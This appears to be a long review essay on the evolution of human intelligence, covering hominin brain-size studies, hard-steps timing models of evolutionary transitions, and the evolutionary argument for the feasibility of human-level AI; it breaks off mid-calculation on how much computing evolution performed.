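Average brain size could have risen in two ways. Large-brained species might have replaced small-brained ones, with little change inside each species, or brains might have grown from generation to generation within species. Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, separated the two by splitting the age of each skull into two parts:

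age of a skull = average age of its species + difference from that average

A study of 285 skulls tested whether brain size increased because larger-brained species replaced smaller-brained ones or because brains grew within species. It repeated the analysis 1,000 times, varying the family tree, the dates and the identification of doubtful skulls. It found clear evidence only for growth within species, and this growth was faster in later species.

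Brain size was also related to body mass between species but not within them. The within-species result is less secure, because 184 of the skulls lacked their own body mass values. Püschel and colleagues gave each of these a value drawn at random from those known for its species, which would tend to hide any relation between brain size and body mass within a species. But another method of filling the gaps gave the same result, and the relation is also weak within living primate species.

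Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, describes a less steady history. He grouped skulls from the broad lineage leading to us into periods of 100,000 years and found little change in brain size from 3.2 to 2.0 million years ago, growth until 1.5 million, another pause until 0.7 million, and growth again until about 10,000 years ago. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* also emphasises long pauses and describes them as hard to explain by processes within species. The results may differ partly because Gingerich followed one broad lineage over time, while Püschel and colleagues estimated trends for separate species. Both found substantial growth in the last several hundred thousand years, and an earlier study, *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis*, found that growth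 in brain size relative to body size accelerated.

Even in the fast periods, brain size changed far more slowly than selection can change it. If brains grew from 450 to 1,350 ml in two million years, or about 80,000 generations, the average increase was 0.0014 per cent per generation. By comparison, the guppies bred for brain size differed by 9 per cent after two generations. Gingerich's figure for the typical change per generation, 0.15 standard deviations, is almost the same as biologists measure in living populations. Since the long-term increase was so slow, most of these changes must have cancelled one another out.

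A lack of inherited variation in brain size is therefore unlikely to have held hominins back. Larger brains must have been only slightly better on average, or better only some of the time. A rare change in the brain's wiring would leave no trace in a skull, so it could still have started the growth in brain size.

### Two late species with small brains

*Homo floresiensis* lived on the Indonesian island of Flores between about 100,000 and 50,000 years ago. It was about a metre tall and had a brain of around 430 ml, no larger than that of *Australopithecus*. It still made sophisticated tools, according to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*. *Homo naledi*, from South Africa, had a brain of 465 to 610 ml and lived at the same time as Neanderthals.

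These species are hard to reconcile with the idea that walking, good hands and tools were bound to lead to large brains. Both walked upright, and *Homo naledi* had a long thumb, although Baker and colleagues found that it fitted the general relation between thumb length and brain size. Püschel and colleagues tested whether the two species followed a different pattern from other hominins, and their main result did not change. An increase in brain size was therefore the usual trend among hominins, but not an inevitable one.

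The conclusions we can draw from *Homo floresiensis* depend on its ancestry, which is disputed. If it descended from a larger-brained species such as *Homo erectus*, its brain shrank on an island where food may have been scarce, as we would expect because brains use a lot of energy. If it descended from an earlier, small-brained hominin, its lineage walked upright for millions of years without evolving a large brain.

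Tools are a poor guide to who made them. Live Science's *160,000-year-old sophisticated stone tools discovered in China may not have been made* describes more than 2,600 stone tools from Xigou in central China, some of which had been attached to handles. Making them took several steps and some planning, but the makers could have been *Homo sapiens*, Denisovans or another species living in the region.

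### Why larger brains became worthwhile

By two million years ago, hominins could walk, grip and cut. Researchers disagree about what then made a larger brain worth the energy it needed.

The primate comparisons are the best evidence that dexterity and tools were responsible, but the timing of early tools is less helpful. Braun, Palcu Rolier and colleagues (2025), in *Early Oldowan technology thrived during Pliocene environmental change in the Turkana Basin*, found sharp-edged tools in Kenyan layers dated to 2.75, 2.58 and 2.44 million years ago. The toolmakers chose their stone carefully and made tools in much the same way for 300,000 years, or about 12,000 generations, while the climate became drier and less stable. Brains hardly grew in that time, so if tool use favored larger brains, making simple flakes was not enough.

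Tools could instead have contributed by improving diet. Braun and colleagues found butchery marks on bones at the same site, and meat and marrow contain far more energy than leaves. A better diet would help to feed a brain that needs about 500 kcal a day, but it doesn't explain why a larger brain was useful. Lions eat more meat than any hominin did, yet they didn't evolve such large brains. Cooking would have released still more energy, but the first phase of brain growth ended about 1.5 million years ago, before the earliest good evidence of controlled fire.

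Social competition would explain why brains kept growing. If animals gain by outwitting their companions, each improvement raises the standard for the next generation, which would also fit an accelerating trend. Primates that live in larger groups also tend to have a larger neocortex. But many monkeys live in large groups without evolving brains like ours, so this account has to explain why the competition went so much further in hominins. Heldstab and colleagues add that if social life alone had enlarged the human brain, people should be less dexterous than their brain size predicts, but they are more dexterous. This is a reasonable objection to a purely social account, although the use of cutlery weakens it.

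In Scientific American's *The Emergence of Intelligence*, the neurobiologist William Calvin argues that language is central to intelligence and that it arose from movement. A throw is too quick to correct once it has begun, so the brain must plan the whole sequence of movements in advance. Calvin calculates that to hit a target twice as far away, the thrower must let go within a time window eight times narrower. Averaging the signals of *n* neurons reduces random timing errors by a factor of √*n*, so the brain would need 8² = 64 times as many neurons for the task. Calvin suggests that circuits enlarged for throwing could also put words in order, and later help with planning.

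Calvin's best evidence comes from stroke patients, who often lose language and the ability to make unfamiliar sequences of hand movements together. The two abilities may share circuits, or they may depend on neighbouring regions that the same stroke damages. Language leaves no fossils, so nobody knows whether it came early enough to drive brain growth. He linked language to a burst of creativity about 50,000 years ago, but beads and handled tools are now known to be much older.

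Accumulated culture is the remaining candidate. Once a group has useful knowledge, an animal that learns it well gains more from its brain, and better learners can preserve more knowledge. González-Forero (2024), in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, built a mathematical model in which brains expanded to the sizes of seven hominin species, but only under certain conditions, including a challenging environment and knowledge that seemed to accumulate. Selection in the model acted on fertility, through egg-bearing follicles that mature late, rather than directly on brain size. The brain grew because the two traits were genetically linked. The model shows one way culture could have contributed to larger brains, but doesn't establish that it did.

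There is little archaeological evidence that early hominins accumulated knowledge. *A continuous record of early human stone tool production* finds no gap in the record long enough to suggest that hominins forgot how to make stone tools between the origin of toolmaking, 3.3 to 3.0 million years ago, and 1.8 million years ago. This is good evidence that they passed the knowledge on, so individuals could have benefited from learning it. But they added very little to it in more than a million years, so there was not much more to learn.

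These accounts can work together, since better tools bring more food, and talking makes toolmaking easier to teach. This feedback could explain why brain growth accelerated. It explains less well why that growth began in one lineage of upright apes and not in *Paranthropus*, which lived alongside it.

### Fifty thousand years with the same brain

Over the last 50,000 years people went from making spears to building spacecraft, and larger brains can't be the reason. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* puts the average for our species late in the Old Stone Age at 1,499 ml, and brains have shrunk somewhat since then.

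The history of living populations makes it likely that their abilities were the same, though brain size alone doesn't prove it. The ancestors of some African peoples began to separate from everyone else's well over 100,000 years ago. Children from all these populations can learn any language or trade they grow up with, so their common ancestors probably had the same capacity. A baby born 50,000 years ago and brought up today could probably become an engineer.

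People today are also much less capable without inherited knowledge. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills starved in the Australian interior, where the Yandruwandha people had lived for generations. The explorers ate nardoo, a local fern, but probably did not know how to prepare it safely. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

A simple model shows how far shared knowledge can grow without any change in individual ability. Suppose each generation loses a fraction *l* of what its parents knew and adds *a* new ideas. Knowledge *K* then changes according to

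*K* in the next generation = (1 − *l*) × *K* + *a*

and levels off at *a*/*l*. If people add one idea per generation and lose 10 per cent, they end up with ten ideas. If they lose only 1 per cent, they end up with a hundred, although nobody has become more inventive. Writing reduces the loss, and larger, better connected populations produce more ideas. The early toolmakers seem to have lost little, so their problem was probably that they added almost nothing.

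Much of what we call human-level intelligence is therefore a property of populations. Evolution had to produce individuals who could learn, teach and improve on what they learned, but not anyone who could invent a plough or an alphabet from nothing. The last step may have been a small biological change, but it may still have been difficult, since chimpanzees learn from one another and yet have added very little to their traditions.

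### Dolphins and the missing technology

Dolphins had large brains long before we did. *The Energy Dissipation Model of the Evolutionary Imperative*, a speculative paper, dates the increase in whale and dolphin brain size to about 20 million years before the human one. That figure is rough, but the gap was certainly many millions of years. Dolphins cooperate, live for decades and learn from their elders. In Shark Bay, Australia, some protect their snouts with sponges while searching the seabed for food, a habit that daughters usually learn from their mothers, but no dolphin is known to have used one tool to make another.

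They have no hands and live in water, where fire is impossible and an object they release may sink or drift away. Because they lack both hands and dry land, they can't show which matters more, but other animals help to separate the effects of the two.

| Animal | Can grasp and manipulate objects | Lives on land | Spends years learning from others | Technology that builds up over generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
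| dolphin | only with its mouth | no | yes | no |
| octopus | yes | no | no | no |
| elephant | yes, with its trunk | yes | yes | no |
| chimpanzee | yes | yes | yes | very little, if any |
| human | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Dolphins' bodies and habitat are enough to explain why they have no advanced technology, since an animal that lives underwater and has no hands could hardly develop metalworking, however intelligent it was. Neither would prevent dolphins from accumulating other kinds of knowledge, such as long stories or detailed plans, but we know too little about their communication to say whether they have. They may also lack human-level cognition, so they are an imperfect test of what such cognition could achieve without hands.

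Unlike dolphins, elephants and chimpanzees live on land and have trunks or hands for manipulating objects, but they have not built up a technology either. The missing factor is more likely the ability to preserve and improve shared knowledge, which probably depends on language, teaching and close imitation. Our lineage may have needed hands to benefit from that ability, but an individual can have it without them. People born without arms learn to talk and reason, and they can contribute to technology that other people build.

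## Statistical models of the timing of evolution's steps

As far as we know, human-level intelligence has evolved only once, so we can learn little about how hard it was to evolve from the number of times it happened, but we can also consider when it happened. Earth is about 4.6 billion years old and will probably support life for only another billion years or so. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued that intelligence would not have evolved so late unless some of the steps leading to it were very improbable.

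### Carter's argument from a coincidence

Mills and colleagues recount that Carter compared three lengths of time. The first is Earth's age when people appeared, about 5 billion years. The second is how long the Sun burns steadily, about 10 billion years, which Carter took as the limit for life on Earth. The third, which is unknown, is the average time intelligence would take to evolve on a planet like ours if the planet lasted forever.

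If intelligence takes far less than 10 billion years to evolve on average, we should find ourselves on a much younger planet, and Carter could think of no reason for a long delay. If the average is close to 5 billion years, it is similar to the timescale set by the physics of stars only by coincidence, since he thought neither depended on the other. Carter preferred to suppose that the average is far longer than the Sun's life, in which case intelligence almost never evolves. On the few planets where it does, it must evolve before the star fails, and it usually takes much of the available time. Observers on those planets would notice the same coincidence that we do.

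*The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) uses radioactive half-lives to show how rarely unrelated timescales match. The length of Earth's year depends on gravity, while the half-lives of radioactive atoms depend on nuclear forces. Of about 3,000 known kinds of radioactive atom, only 38 have a half-life within a factor of ten of one year. But matches are this rare because half-lives vary so widely, from tiny fractions of a second to far longer than the age of the universe. If we had reason to think that intelligence takes between one and ten billion years to evolve, a rough match with the Sun's lifetime would not be surprising.

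The argument from our late arrival also assumes that intelligence could have evolved at any time. If it could have, and the average wait were 500 million years, the chance that it would still be missing after 4 billion years would be e^(−8), or about 1 in 3,000. This calculation doesn't apply if something, such as a lack of oxygen, made intelligence impossible for most of that time. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) describes our late position as only "weak evidence" that intelligence evolves slowly.

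### Five locks and one hour

In *The Great Filter*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) worked out what Carter's idea implies for the steps along the way. He imagines people who each have one hour to open five combination locks in order by trial and error. The locks have from one to five dials, with ten numbers on each, so every lock takes ten times as long as the one before. Almost everyone fails, and the last column covers only the rare people who open all five in time.

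| Lock | Usual average time | Average time among those who succeed |
|---|---|---|
| one dial | 36 seconds | 35 seconds |
| two dials | 6 minutes | 4.5 minutes |
| three dials | 1 hour | 12 minutes |
| four dials | 10 hours | 14 minutes |
| five dials | 100 hours | 14 minutes |
| time left over | – | 14 minutes |

The five-dial lock is ten times as hard as the four-dial lock, but successful people spend the same time on each, because nobody who spent ten hours on one lock succeeded. This is an observation selection effect, and it applies to us because only planets where every step succeeded have anyone to study when the steps happened.

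The time an evolutionary step took indicates its difficulty only if the step was easy, because easy steps take about their usual time. The argument from elapsed time therefore fails for the hard steps it is supposed to identify. If two steps were both very improbable, the one that took longer was not necessarily the harder.

Whitmire disputes Carter's related argument about selection effects and the origin of life, as *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) explains. Carter reasoned that we were bound to find life on our own planet whether life starts easily or hardly ever, so finding it is not evidence for either. Whitmire replies that we should judge the evidence from the standpoint of a time before life began. Earth was then an ordinary planet of its kind, so the later appearance of life here suggests that life often starts on such planets. This disagreement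 is about how observers should reason from their own existence, and it doesn't affect the figures for the locks, which describe only the successful cases.

### The mathematics of hard steps

A hard step is a necessary step whose average waiting time is long compared with the time a planet stays habitable. If the average wait is ten times the habitable period, the step happens on roughly 10 per cent of planets, and if it is a thousand times that period, on roughly 0.1 per cent. In both cases the chance per year hardly changes during the habitable period. On planets where the step does happen, it is therefore about equally likely to happen in any year of that period, and its average date is the middle of the period, however hard the step is.

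With *n* hard steps that must happen in order, the chance of completing them all is approximately

chance of success = *T*ⁿ ÷ (*n*! × *τ*₁ × *τ*₂ × … × *τ*ₙ)

The chance of success is proportional to *T*ⁿ because each of the *n* steps has *T* years in which to happen, and it is divided by *n*! because only one of the *n*! possible orders is right. For two steps with average waits of 10 and 100 windows, the chance is 1 ÷ (2 × 10 × 100), or 1 in 2,000. Doubling the window would make success four times as likely with two steps and 32 times as likely with five.

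The difficulties *τ* affect only how often planets succeed. Among successful planets, the dates of the steps behave like *n* points thrown at random onto a line of length *T* and then numbered from left to right. Two results follow, which Lingam and Loeb also give in *Role of stellar physics in regulating the critical steps for life* (2018):

average gap between steps = *T* ÷ (*n* + 1)

chance that the last step comes before time *t* = (*t* ÷ *T*)ⁿ

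With four hard steps in 5 billion years, the average dates over many planets are 1, 2, 3 and 4 billion years, with a billion years left at the end. The time remaining behaves like another gap, so it is also evidence about the number of steps. The dates on any one planet can be far from these averages.

Estimates of *T* have fallen since Carter wrote. Mills and colleagues cite models in which the biosphere, or at least its land plants, will die out in 1.0 to 1.9 billion years, as the planet warms or plants run short of carbon dioxide. We would then have evolved after 70 to 80 per cent of the habitable time, instead of Carter's 50 per cent. If there were seven hard steps, the chance of completing the last one by the 80 per cent mark would be 0.8⁷, or about 21 per cent, so seven steps are compatible with when we evolved. By the 50 per cent mark, the chance would be 0.5⁷, or less than 1 per cent,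 which is why Carter allowed for only one or two.

Many small steps would fit the timing less well. Suppose intelligence needed 1,000 steps with an average wait of 4 million years each. The total would be about 4 billion years, and chance would rarely change it by more than about 250 million. The total would be very predictable, but nothing would explain why it was close to the life of the planet, which is Carter's coincidence. If the usual total were much longer than the window, intelligence would evolve on only a few planets, almost at the end of their windows, whereas about a fifth of ours remains. This counts somewhat against explaining the whole delay by a long accumulation of refinements, unless the environment also set their pace.

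### Hard steps since the first brains

We can use the same model to ask whether there was room for a hard step in the history of animals. Suppose human intelligence was the last of five hard steps and arrived after 4 billion years. The other four then fall at random in those 4 billion years. To find the chance that at least one of them came recently, we calculate the chance that all four came earlier and subtract it from 1:

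last 6 million years: 1 − (1 − 6/4,000)⁴ = 1 − 0.9985⁴ = 0.6 per cent

last 600 million years: 1 − (1 − 600/4,000)⁴ = 1 − 0.85⁴ = 48 per cent

The answer depends on how many hard steps there were in all.

| Hard steps, including human intelligence | Chance that the last comes within 80% of the window | Chance of another in the last 600 million years | Chance of another in the last 6 million years |
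|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64% | 15% | 0.15% |
| 3 | 51% | 28% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 33% | 48% | 0.6% |
| 7 | 21% | 62% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 11% | 77% | 1.3% |

Six million years covers most of the time since our lineage split from that of chimpanzees. Upright walking, skilled hands and language are therefore very unlikely to have been separate hard steps. One of them, or some other change in the same period, could have been a hard step, but two hard steps are very unlikely to have occurred so close together.

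The first bilaterians lived roughly 600 million years ago. With five hard steps, there is about an even chance that at least one besides human intelligence has occurred since then, and an 11 per cent chance that two or more have. The model therefore allows, but does not require, a hard step between the first brains and humans. It can't be used to determine whether such a step concerned movement or thought, because the calculation uses only dates.

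A hard step, one that most planets never complete, is very unlikely to happen twice on the same planet. Fast movement guided by sharp vision evolved independently in three lineages, and large brains with good problem solving in about five, so neither looks like a hard step for animals that already had neurons and muscles. Timing is also evidence against movement and eyes being two separate hard steps. The first trails and the first known eyes are 40 million years apart. If there were five hard steps in all, the chance of a given pair of consecutive steps falling within that time of each other would be about 4 per cent. An earlier trait that all these lineages inherited, such as the neuron, could still have been a hard step.

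A step can also be slow without being hard in Carter's sense. Suppose the change that led to human intelligence had an average wait of 400 million years once animals could see and move well. It would almost certainly happen within a window of several billion years, so it would not be a hard step. But it would account for most of the time between the first eyes and us. Even if we knew there were no hard steps, we could not conclude that thinking evolved quickly after bodies did.

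A low chance per year also doesn't have to mean a shortage of mutations. Perhaps a brain like ours was a net advantage only in unusual circumstances, such as in an animal with free hands and companions worth learning from. If those circumstances arose at random and very rarely, the formulas would be the same.

### How improbable the steps were

In *The timing of evolutionary transitions suggests intelligent life is rare*, Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Anders Sandberg and colleagues (2021) tried to estimate how difficult the steps were. They used four transitions, the origins of life, eukaryotic cells, sexual reproduction and intelligence. They started with a very wide range of possible rates and asked which ones fitted the dates of the transitions on Earth, given that all four had happened. They concluded that the expected waiting times probably exceed Earth's lifetime, perhaps by many orders of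 magnitude.

The figure of "many orders of magnitude" comes largely from the study's starting assumptions. Once a step is hard, its date looks much the same whether it normally takes ten times or ten million times the life of a planet. If researchers begin by treating enormous waiting times as plausible, the dates won't rule out many of them. The study gives some support to the idea that there were hard steps, but much less to any estimate of how hard they were. It also assumes that intelligence elsewhere would need similar transitions.

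### Which steps researchers have proposed

Mills and colleagues collected eight published lists of hard steps and combined entries that described nearly the same event. They left out lists that simply adopted the "major transitions in evolution", a separate attempt by biologists to describe how living things became more complex. The table shows how many lists include each candidate step.

| Candidate | Lists that include it |
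|---|---|
| origin of life | 8 |
| *Homo sapiens* | 8 |
| eukaryotic cells | 6 |
| photosynthesis that releases oxygen | 5 |
| complex multicellular animals | 4 |
| first lasting rise of oxygen in the air | 2 |
| animal intelligence | 1 |
| precursor of the eye | 1 |
| chordates (vertebrates and their closest relatives) | 1 |
| internal skeleton | 1 |
| fermentation of glucose | 1 |
| respiration using oxygen | 1 |
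| ecosystems on land | 1 |

Animal intelligence appears only on a 1996 list by the planetary scientist Christopher McKay. Chordates, the skeleton and the precursor of the eye all come from a list in a 1986 book by the physicists John Barrow and Frank Tipler. Only their list therefore gives much support to the idea that animal bodies and senses were the hard part, and no list includes movement itself. On more than half of the lists, every candidate except *Homo sapiens* dates from long before there were animals.

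The agreement about *Homo sapiens* is weaker evidence than it looks, because the lists were attempts to explain how humans came to exist. The entry also combines separate events, since the authors agree that some step on the way to humans was hard but disagree about which one. Carter wrote of "the final breakthrough in cerebral development", while others wrote of human intelligence or civilisation. Civilisation is a poor candidate by itself, because farming began independently in several regions.

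Barrow and Tipler suggested three tests for a hard step. It must have happened only once, it must involve many genes, and intelligence must be impossible without it. They required many genes because a complicated trait should leave traces even in descendants that have lost it, so a second origin is less likely to have gone unnoticed. Hanson and Watson (2008) added that hard steps should be spread fairly evenly through time.

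The five most popular candidates in the table pass the last test well. Mills and colleagues find that the gaps between them average 0.84 billion years, with a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.4 billion, or about 24 to 48 per cent of the average. For Hanson's locks, the standard deviation is at least 76 per cent of the average, which suggests that the candidates are more evenly spaced than we should expect. Four gaps are too few to prove anything, but researchers may have preferred candidates that were well spaced, which would make the spacing weaker evidence for the model.

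Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, again list only two steps, the genetic code and symbolic language, which closely resemble Carter's original pair. They look for steps in which a code and the machinery that reads it must arise together. A gene is useless without molecules to translate it, but genes carry the instructions for making those molecules. Similarly, a word whose meaning is purely conventional is useless to a speaker whose companions cannot interpret it. They argue that evolution can reach such a system only by a narrow path, and that small disturbances drive it off that path.

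If they are right, the late bottleneck was cognitive, and better eyes or limbs would not have removed it. Unlike the timing models, their argument gives a reason why language might be hard to evolve. But they present it as a conjecture, and calls with simple meanings could have been useful long before syntax evolved. If language could evolve gradually in this way, it would be much less improbable.

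### A history with no hard steps

Mills and colleagues propose that none of these steps was hard. They accept that several seem to have happened only once, but deny that this makes them improbable. Other origins may have died out without trace, as could easily happen to the small groups that Vermeij studied. Or the first lineage to acquire an innovation may have occupied the available ways of life and kept later lineages out. A successful lineage may also destroy the conditions it arose in. Photosynthesis, for example, added oxygen to the air, and life probably could not start again in such air.

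The amoeba *Paulinella chromatophora* shows how a second origin might go unnoticed. Plants and algae inherited their photosynthetic structures from an ancestor that took in a bacterium more than a billion years ago, and many biologists considered that event unique. *Paulinella* acquired similar structures from a different bacterium only 90 to 140 million years ago. Biologists know of just three photosynthetic species in its group. If these had died out in the Precambrian, palaeontologists would almost certainly not have recognised their fossils as evidence of a second origin.

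Mills and colleagues suggest that human intelligence may similarly have evolved more than once, among hominins or other primates, and that our species drove the others to extinction. This is possible, but Neanderthals were such close relatives that they probably inherited much of their intelligence from the ancestor they shared with us, so they would not show that a more distant lineage could evolve it too.

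Mills and colleagues explain the dates by environmental constraints. They propose that each step had its own window of suitable conditions, which opened only after earlier life and geological change had altered the planet. On their reading of the oxygen record, people could not have lived permanently on Earth during the first 91 per cent of its history. In their account, humans appeared late because suitable conditions arose late, a kind of delay that Carter could not think of.

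This is a good answer to Carter's claim that intelligence should have appeared on a much younger Earth, but it leaves the last 400 million years unexplained. It also moves part of the coincidence from biology to geology. If oxygen normally takes as long to build up as a planet stays habitable, we need to know why. Mills and colleagues suggest that Earth may have been slow and that other planets could change faster. They also admit that if the necessary environmental changes were improbable, there would still be hard steps, but these would be events in a planet's history instead of biological innovations.

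### Watson's defence of hard steps

Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, keeps the hard steps but adds delays. He notes that about half a billion years passed between the origin of oxygen-producing photosynthesis and the lasting rise of oxygen. At least another billion passed between the first eukaryotes and the changes their descendants helped bring about near the end of the Proterozoic, around 540 million years ago. He assumes that the next hard step cannot happen during these delays.

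If the delays add up to *D*, only *T* − *D* is left for random waiting. The steps spread out over that shorter time, and the average date of the last one becomes

*D* + *n* × (*T* − *D*) ÷ (*n* + 1) = (*n* × *T* + *D*) ÷ (*n* + 1)

Watson takes *T* as about 5.7 billion years and places the appearance of humans 80 per cent of the way through it. Four hard steps fit best without delays, but with delays of 1.5 billion years the best value of *n*, the number of hard steps, is about 2.7, so he concludes that there were two or three. He favours photosynthesis, eukaryotic cells and human intelligence. He rejects complex multicellular life as a hard step because it arose several times.

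On this account, the only animal ability that was a hard step is whatever separates us from our closest relatives. Watson counts that step as improbable because he sees no fundamental reason why a technological species could not have arisen at any time in the last 500 million years. This shows that the wait was long, but not that a rare innovation caused it.

Watson also considers hard steps the simplest explanation for our failure to find intelligent life elsewhere. But that failure is limited evidence, since most researchers who search for signals think they have covered too little of the sky and too few of the possible signals to be surprised at finding nothing.

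*Chance and purpose in the evolution of biospheres* (Donoghue, Lenton and colleagues, 2025) introduces the journal issue in which Watson's paper appeared. It summarises his argument without criticising it, but also describes other work relevant to that argument. Horne and colleagues modelled the supply of phosphorus, a nutrient that limits photosynthesis, and found that the earlier photosynthesis begins, the longer oxygen takes to build up. An early start buries phosphorus in rocks that release it only after the air contains oxygen, and in some runs of the model oxygen never built up.

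Horne's result doesn't fit well with either side's account. Watson adds a fixed total for the delays, but in Horne's model the delay depends on when the step happened. Mills and colleagues suggest that oxygen may have been bound to accumulate once photosynthesis existed, but in some of Horne's runs it never did.

Donoghue and colleagues also describe Australian microfossils that Javaux interprets as eukaryotes, some of them hundreds of millions of years older than any known before. If eukaryotes followed soon after the rise of oxygen, their origin looks more like a response to new conditions than a hard step. Watson himself raises this possibility.

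### Findings that could decide between them

Looking for oxygen on other planets with telescopes may be the clearest test. If Mills and colleagues are right, many Earth-like planets that are old enough should have oxygen-rich air. Watson predicts that we will almost certainly find none, even if microbes are common, because oxygen-releasing photosynthesis was a hard step. Oxygen together with methane would be better evidence of life than oxygen alone, which some chemical reactions produce without life. The two gases react with each other, so something must keep replacing them. Finding no oxygen would leave both biological and geological hard steps possible.

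These observations would be evidence about photosynthesis but not about brains, because a planet could have forests and fish and still lack anything like a human. To learn whether intelligence was a hard step, astronomers would need to look for signs of technology. Mills and colleagues expect these signs to be common on sufficiently old Earth-like planets if no step was hard.

Researchers can also test the two accounts on Earth. A second independent origin of any candidate step would be strong evidence that it was not hard. Better estimates of when each environmental window opened would also help. A step that soon followed was probably held back by the environment, while one that came a billion years later probably was not. For intelligence, the most useful discovery would be a communication system with symbols and syntax in a distant relative of humans, such as a dolphin. Language would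 then be a poor candidate for a hard step, and researchers would have to look again at hands, habitats and the energy brains use to explain what held other animals back.

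## What evolution's record implies for building machine intelligence

If mutation and selection could produce human intelligence without a plan, engineers who do plan should be able to match it. Moravec made this argument in 1976 by comparing intelligence to flight. Birds, bats and insects flew long before anyone built an aeroplane, which showed that things heavier than air can fly. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers argued more formally that because evolution produced human intelligence by ordinary physical means, people can probably build human-level AI before long.

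### The argument, premise by premise

Both men left several assumptions unstated. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, wrote them out in two versions. They call one the argument from problem difficulty:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, producing human intelligence was not extremely hard for evolution.
3. If it was not extremely hard for evolution, it is not extremely hard for engineers.
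4. If it is not extremely hard for engineers, they will probably do it before long.

The other version keeps the first two premises but replaces the rest with the claim that computers will soon be fast enough to repeat evolution's search on a human timescale. Engineers would not need to understand intelligence. They would let programs evolve by selection, as Gupta and colleagues did with simulated bodies.

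Shulman and Bostrom accept the first premise and are willing to grant the fourth. The third premise needs evidence from outside evolution. Shulman's slides for a talk, *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, list fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission as things that are hard for evolution but fairly easy for a modern civilisation. But evolution has also produced animals that grow from a single cell, heal their own wounds and live on grass, and no engineer has built a machine that does the same.

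Shulman treats evolution's success as an upper limit on how hard it is to build intelligence. But that limit is the amount of searching evolution did, which was enormous, so knowing it helps only those who can do as much or find a shortcut.

### Two rules for reasoning about observers

The second premise has a different problem, which Shulman explains by comparing intelligence with sonar. Bats and dolphins have sonar, so it probably isn't extremely hard to evolve. If it were, we would expect to live on a planet without it. We can't say the same of intelligence, because intelligent observers always live on a planet where intelligence evolved. In Shulman and Bostrom's example, this is true both in a universe where most planets with life produce human-level intelligence and in one where only 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ do.

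Philosophers disagree about whether our own existence is evidence for one or the other. Shulman and Bostrom use a coin toss to compare the two leading rules for deciding this. Ten people will exist if a fair coin lands heads, and a thousand if it lands tails. Each person sits alone in a numbered room and knows how the toss worked. You discover that your room is one of the first ten, and you have to judge how likely it is that the coin landed heads.

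The self-sampling assumption tells you to reason as if you were a random pick from all the observers who exist in your reference class, the group you count yourself among. After heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms, but after tails only 1 per cent of people are. The probability of heads is therefore

(½ × 1) ÷ (½ × 1 + ½ × 0.01) = 100/101, or about 99 per cent

Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is also evidence for hypotheses with more observers. Before you learn your room number, you should think tails 100 times as likely as heads, because tails creates 100 times as many people. Your low room number then favours heads by the same factor, so heads and tails end up equally likely.

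| Rule | Probability of heads before you know your room | Probability of heads once you know it is one of the first ten |
|---|---|---|
| self-sampling | 50% | 99% |
| self-sampling with self-indication | 1% | 50% |

Shulman has another example that makes self-indication more appealing. A radio show tosses a coin and phones one random number from the directory on heads, or 100 random numbers on tails. If your phone rings, tails is much more likely. Self-indication treats existing like getting a call. A critic can reply that the people the show didn't phone still exist, whereas there is no one who failed to exist.

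The rules give very different answers about intelligence. Under self-sampling, our existence does not help us choose between the two universes, because all evolved observers in both come from planets where intelligence evolved. Self-indication multiplies the odds in favour of the universe where intelligence evolves easily by 10¹⁰⁰⁰, since it contains that many times as many observers like us. Even if all the other evidence favoured the hard universe by a trillion trillion to one, it would make no practical difference.

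Self-indication does not favour the easiest possible evolution, though. If intelligence usually appeared early, few civilisations would arrive as late as we did, and if it were common nearby, we might have seen signs of it. Many people also find it hard to accept that, under this rule, anyone who gives even a tiny probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must become certain that we live in one. It seems unwise to base a forecast about AI on a rule that settles a biological question using so little biological evidence, so the rest of this section uses self-sampling.

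### What clever animals can tell engineers

Under self-sampling, we can still learn from traits that evolved outside our own ancestry, because we could have existed without them. Suppose we think it equally likely that echolocation evolves on 1 per cent or 100 per cent of planets like ours. Finding it here makes the second possibility 100 times as likely as the first. Problem solving evolved separately in octopuses, crows and elephants, and Shulman and Bostrom conclude that this is similar evidence against any very difficult step between the first nervous systems and minds at the level of crows or elephants. We can't tell in this way how difficult the remaining steps to human intelligence were, because no other lineage has completed them.

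Shulman sees three remaining possibilities. Human-level intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve once animals have simple nervous systems. Getting from clever animals to people may have required a very improbable step. Or the improbable step may have come earlier, if the worm-like ancestor we share with octopuses happened to have a nervous system that evolution could extend unusually far.

An improbable step early in evolution would probably matter least to engineers, because they already have working computers and can study the nerve cells of simple animals in the laboratory. An improbable step near the end would be a bigger problem, because only the human brain would contain what they needed to copy. The timing models allow one such step since our lineage split from that of chimpanzees, but hardly two.

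*Computation complexity of AGI design* describes how one very improbable step could fit a record of gradual change. It divides the brain into an easy part, which selection improves steadily, and a hard part, whose job is at first done by a crude substitute. The hard part then appears by extraordinary luck and replaces the substitute, and selection goes on improving the easy part. This speculative model doesn't identify either part in a real brain, but it shows that steady brain growth does not rule out such a step.

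The evidence from animals could also mislead us in either direction. Crow intelligence may rest on methods that evolution could never have extended to a human level, much as a chess program that beats every human player can't easily be adapted to other work. On the other hand, the lack of a second technological species is weak evidence that the last stretch of evolution toward human intelligence was hard. Shulman and Bostrom, like Mills and colleagues, point out that the first such species may prevent later ones from emerging.

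### How much computing evolution did

To judge the second version of the argument, we need to know how large evolution's search was. Shulman and Bostrom count neurons, because testing a simulated animal means running its brain. They assume 10¹⁹ insects alive at any time, each with the 100,000 neurons of a fruit fly, which makes 10²⁴. They multiply by ten to allow for all other animals. To replay a billion years in one year, a computer would have to run these 10²⁵ neurons a billion times faster than life:

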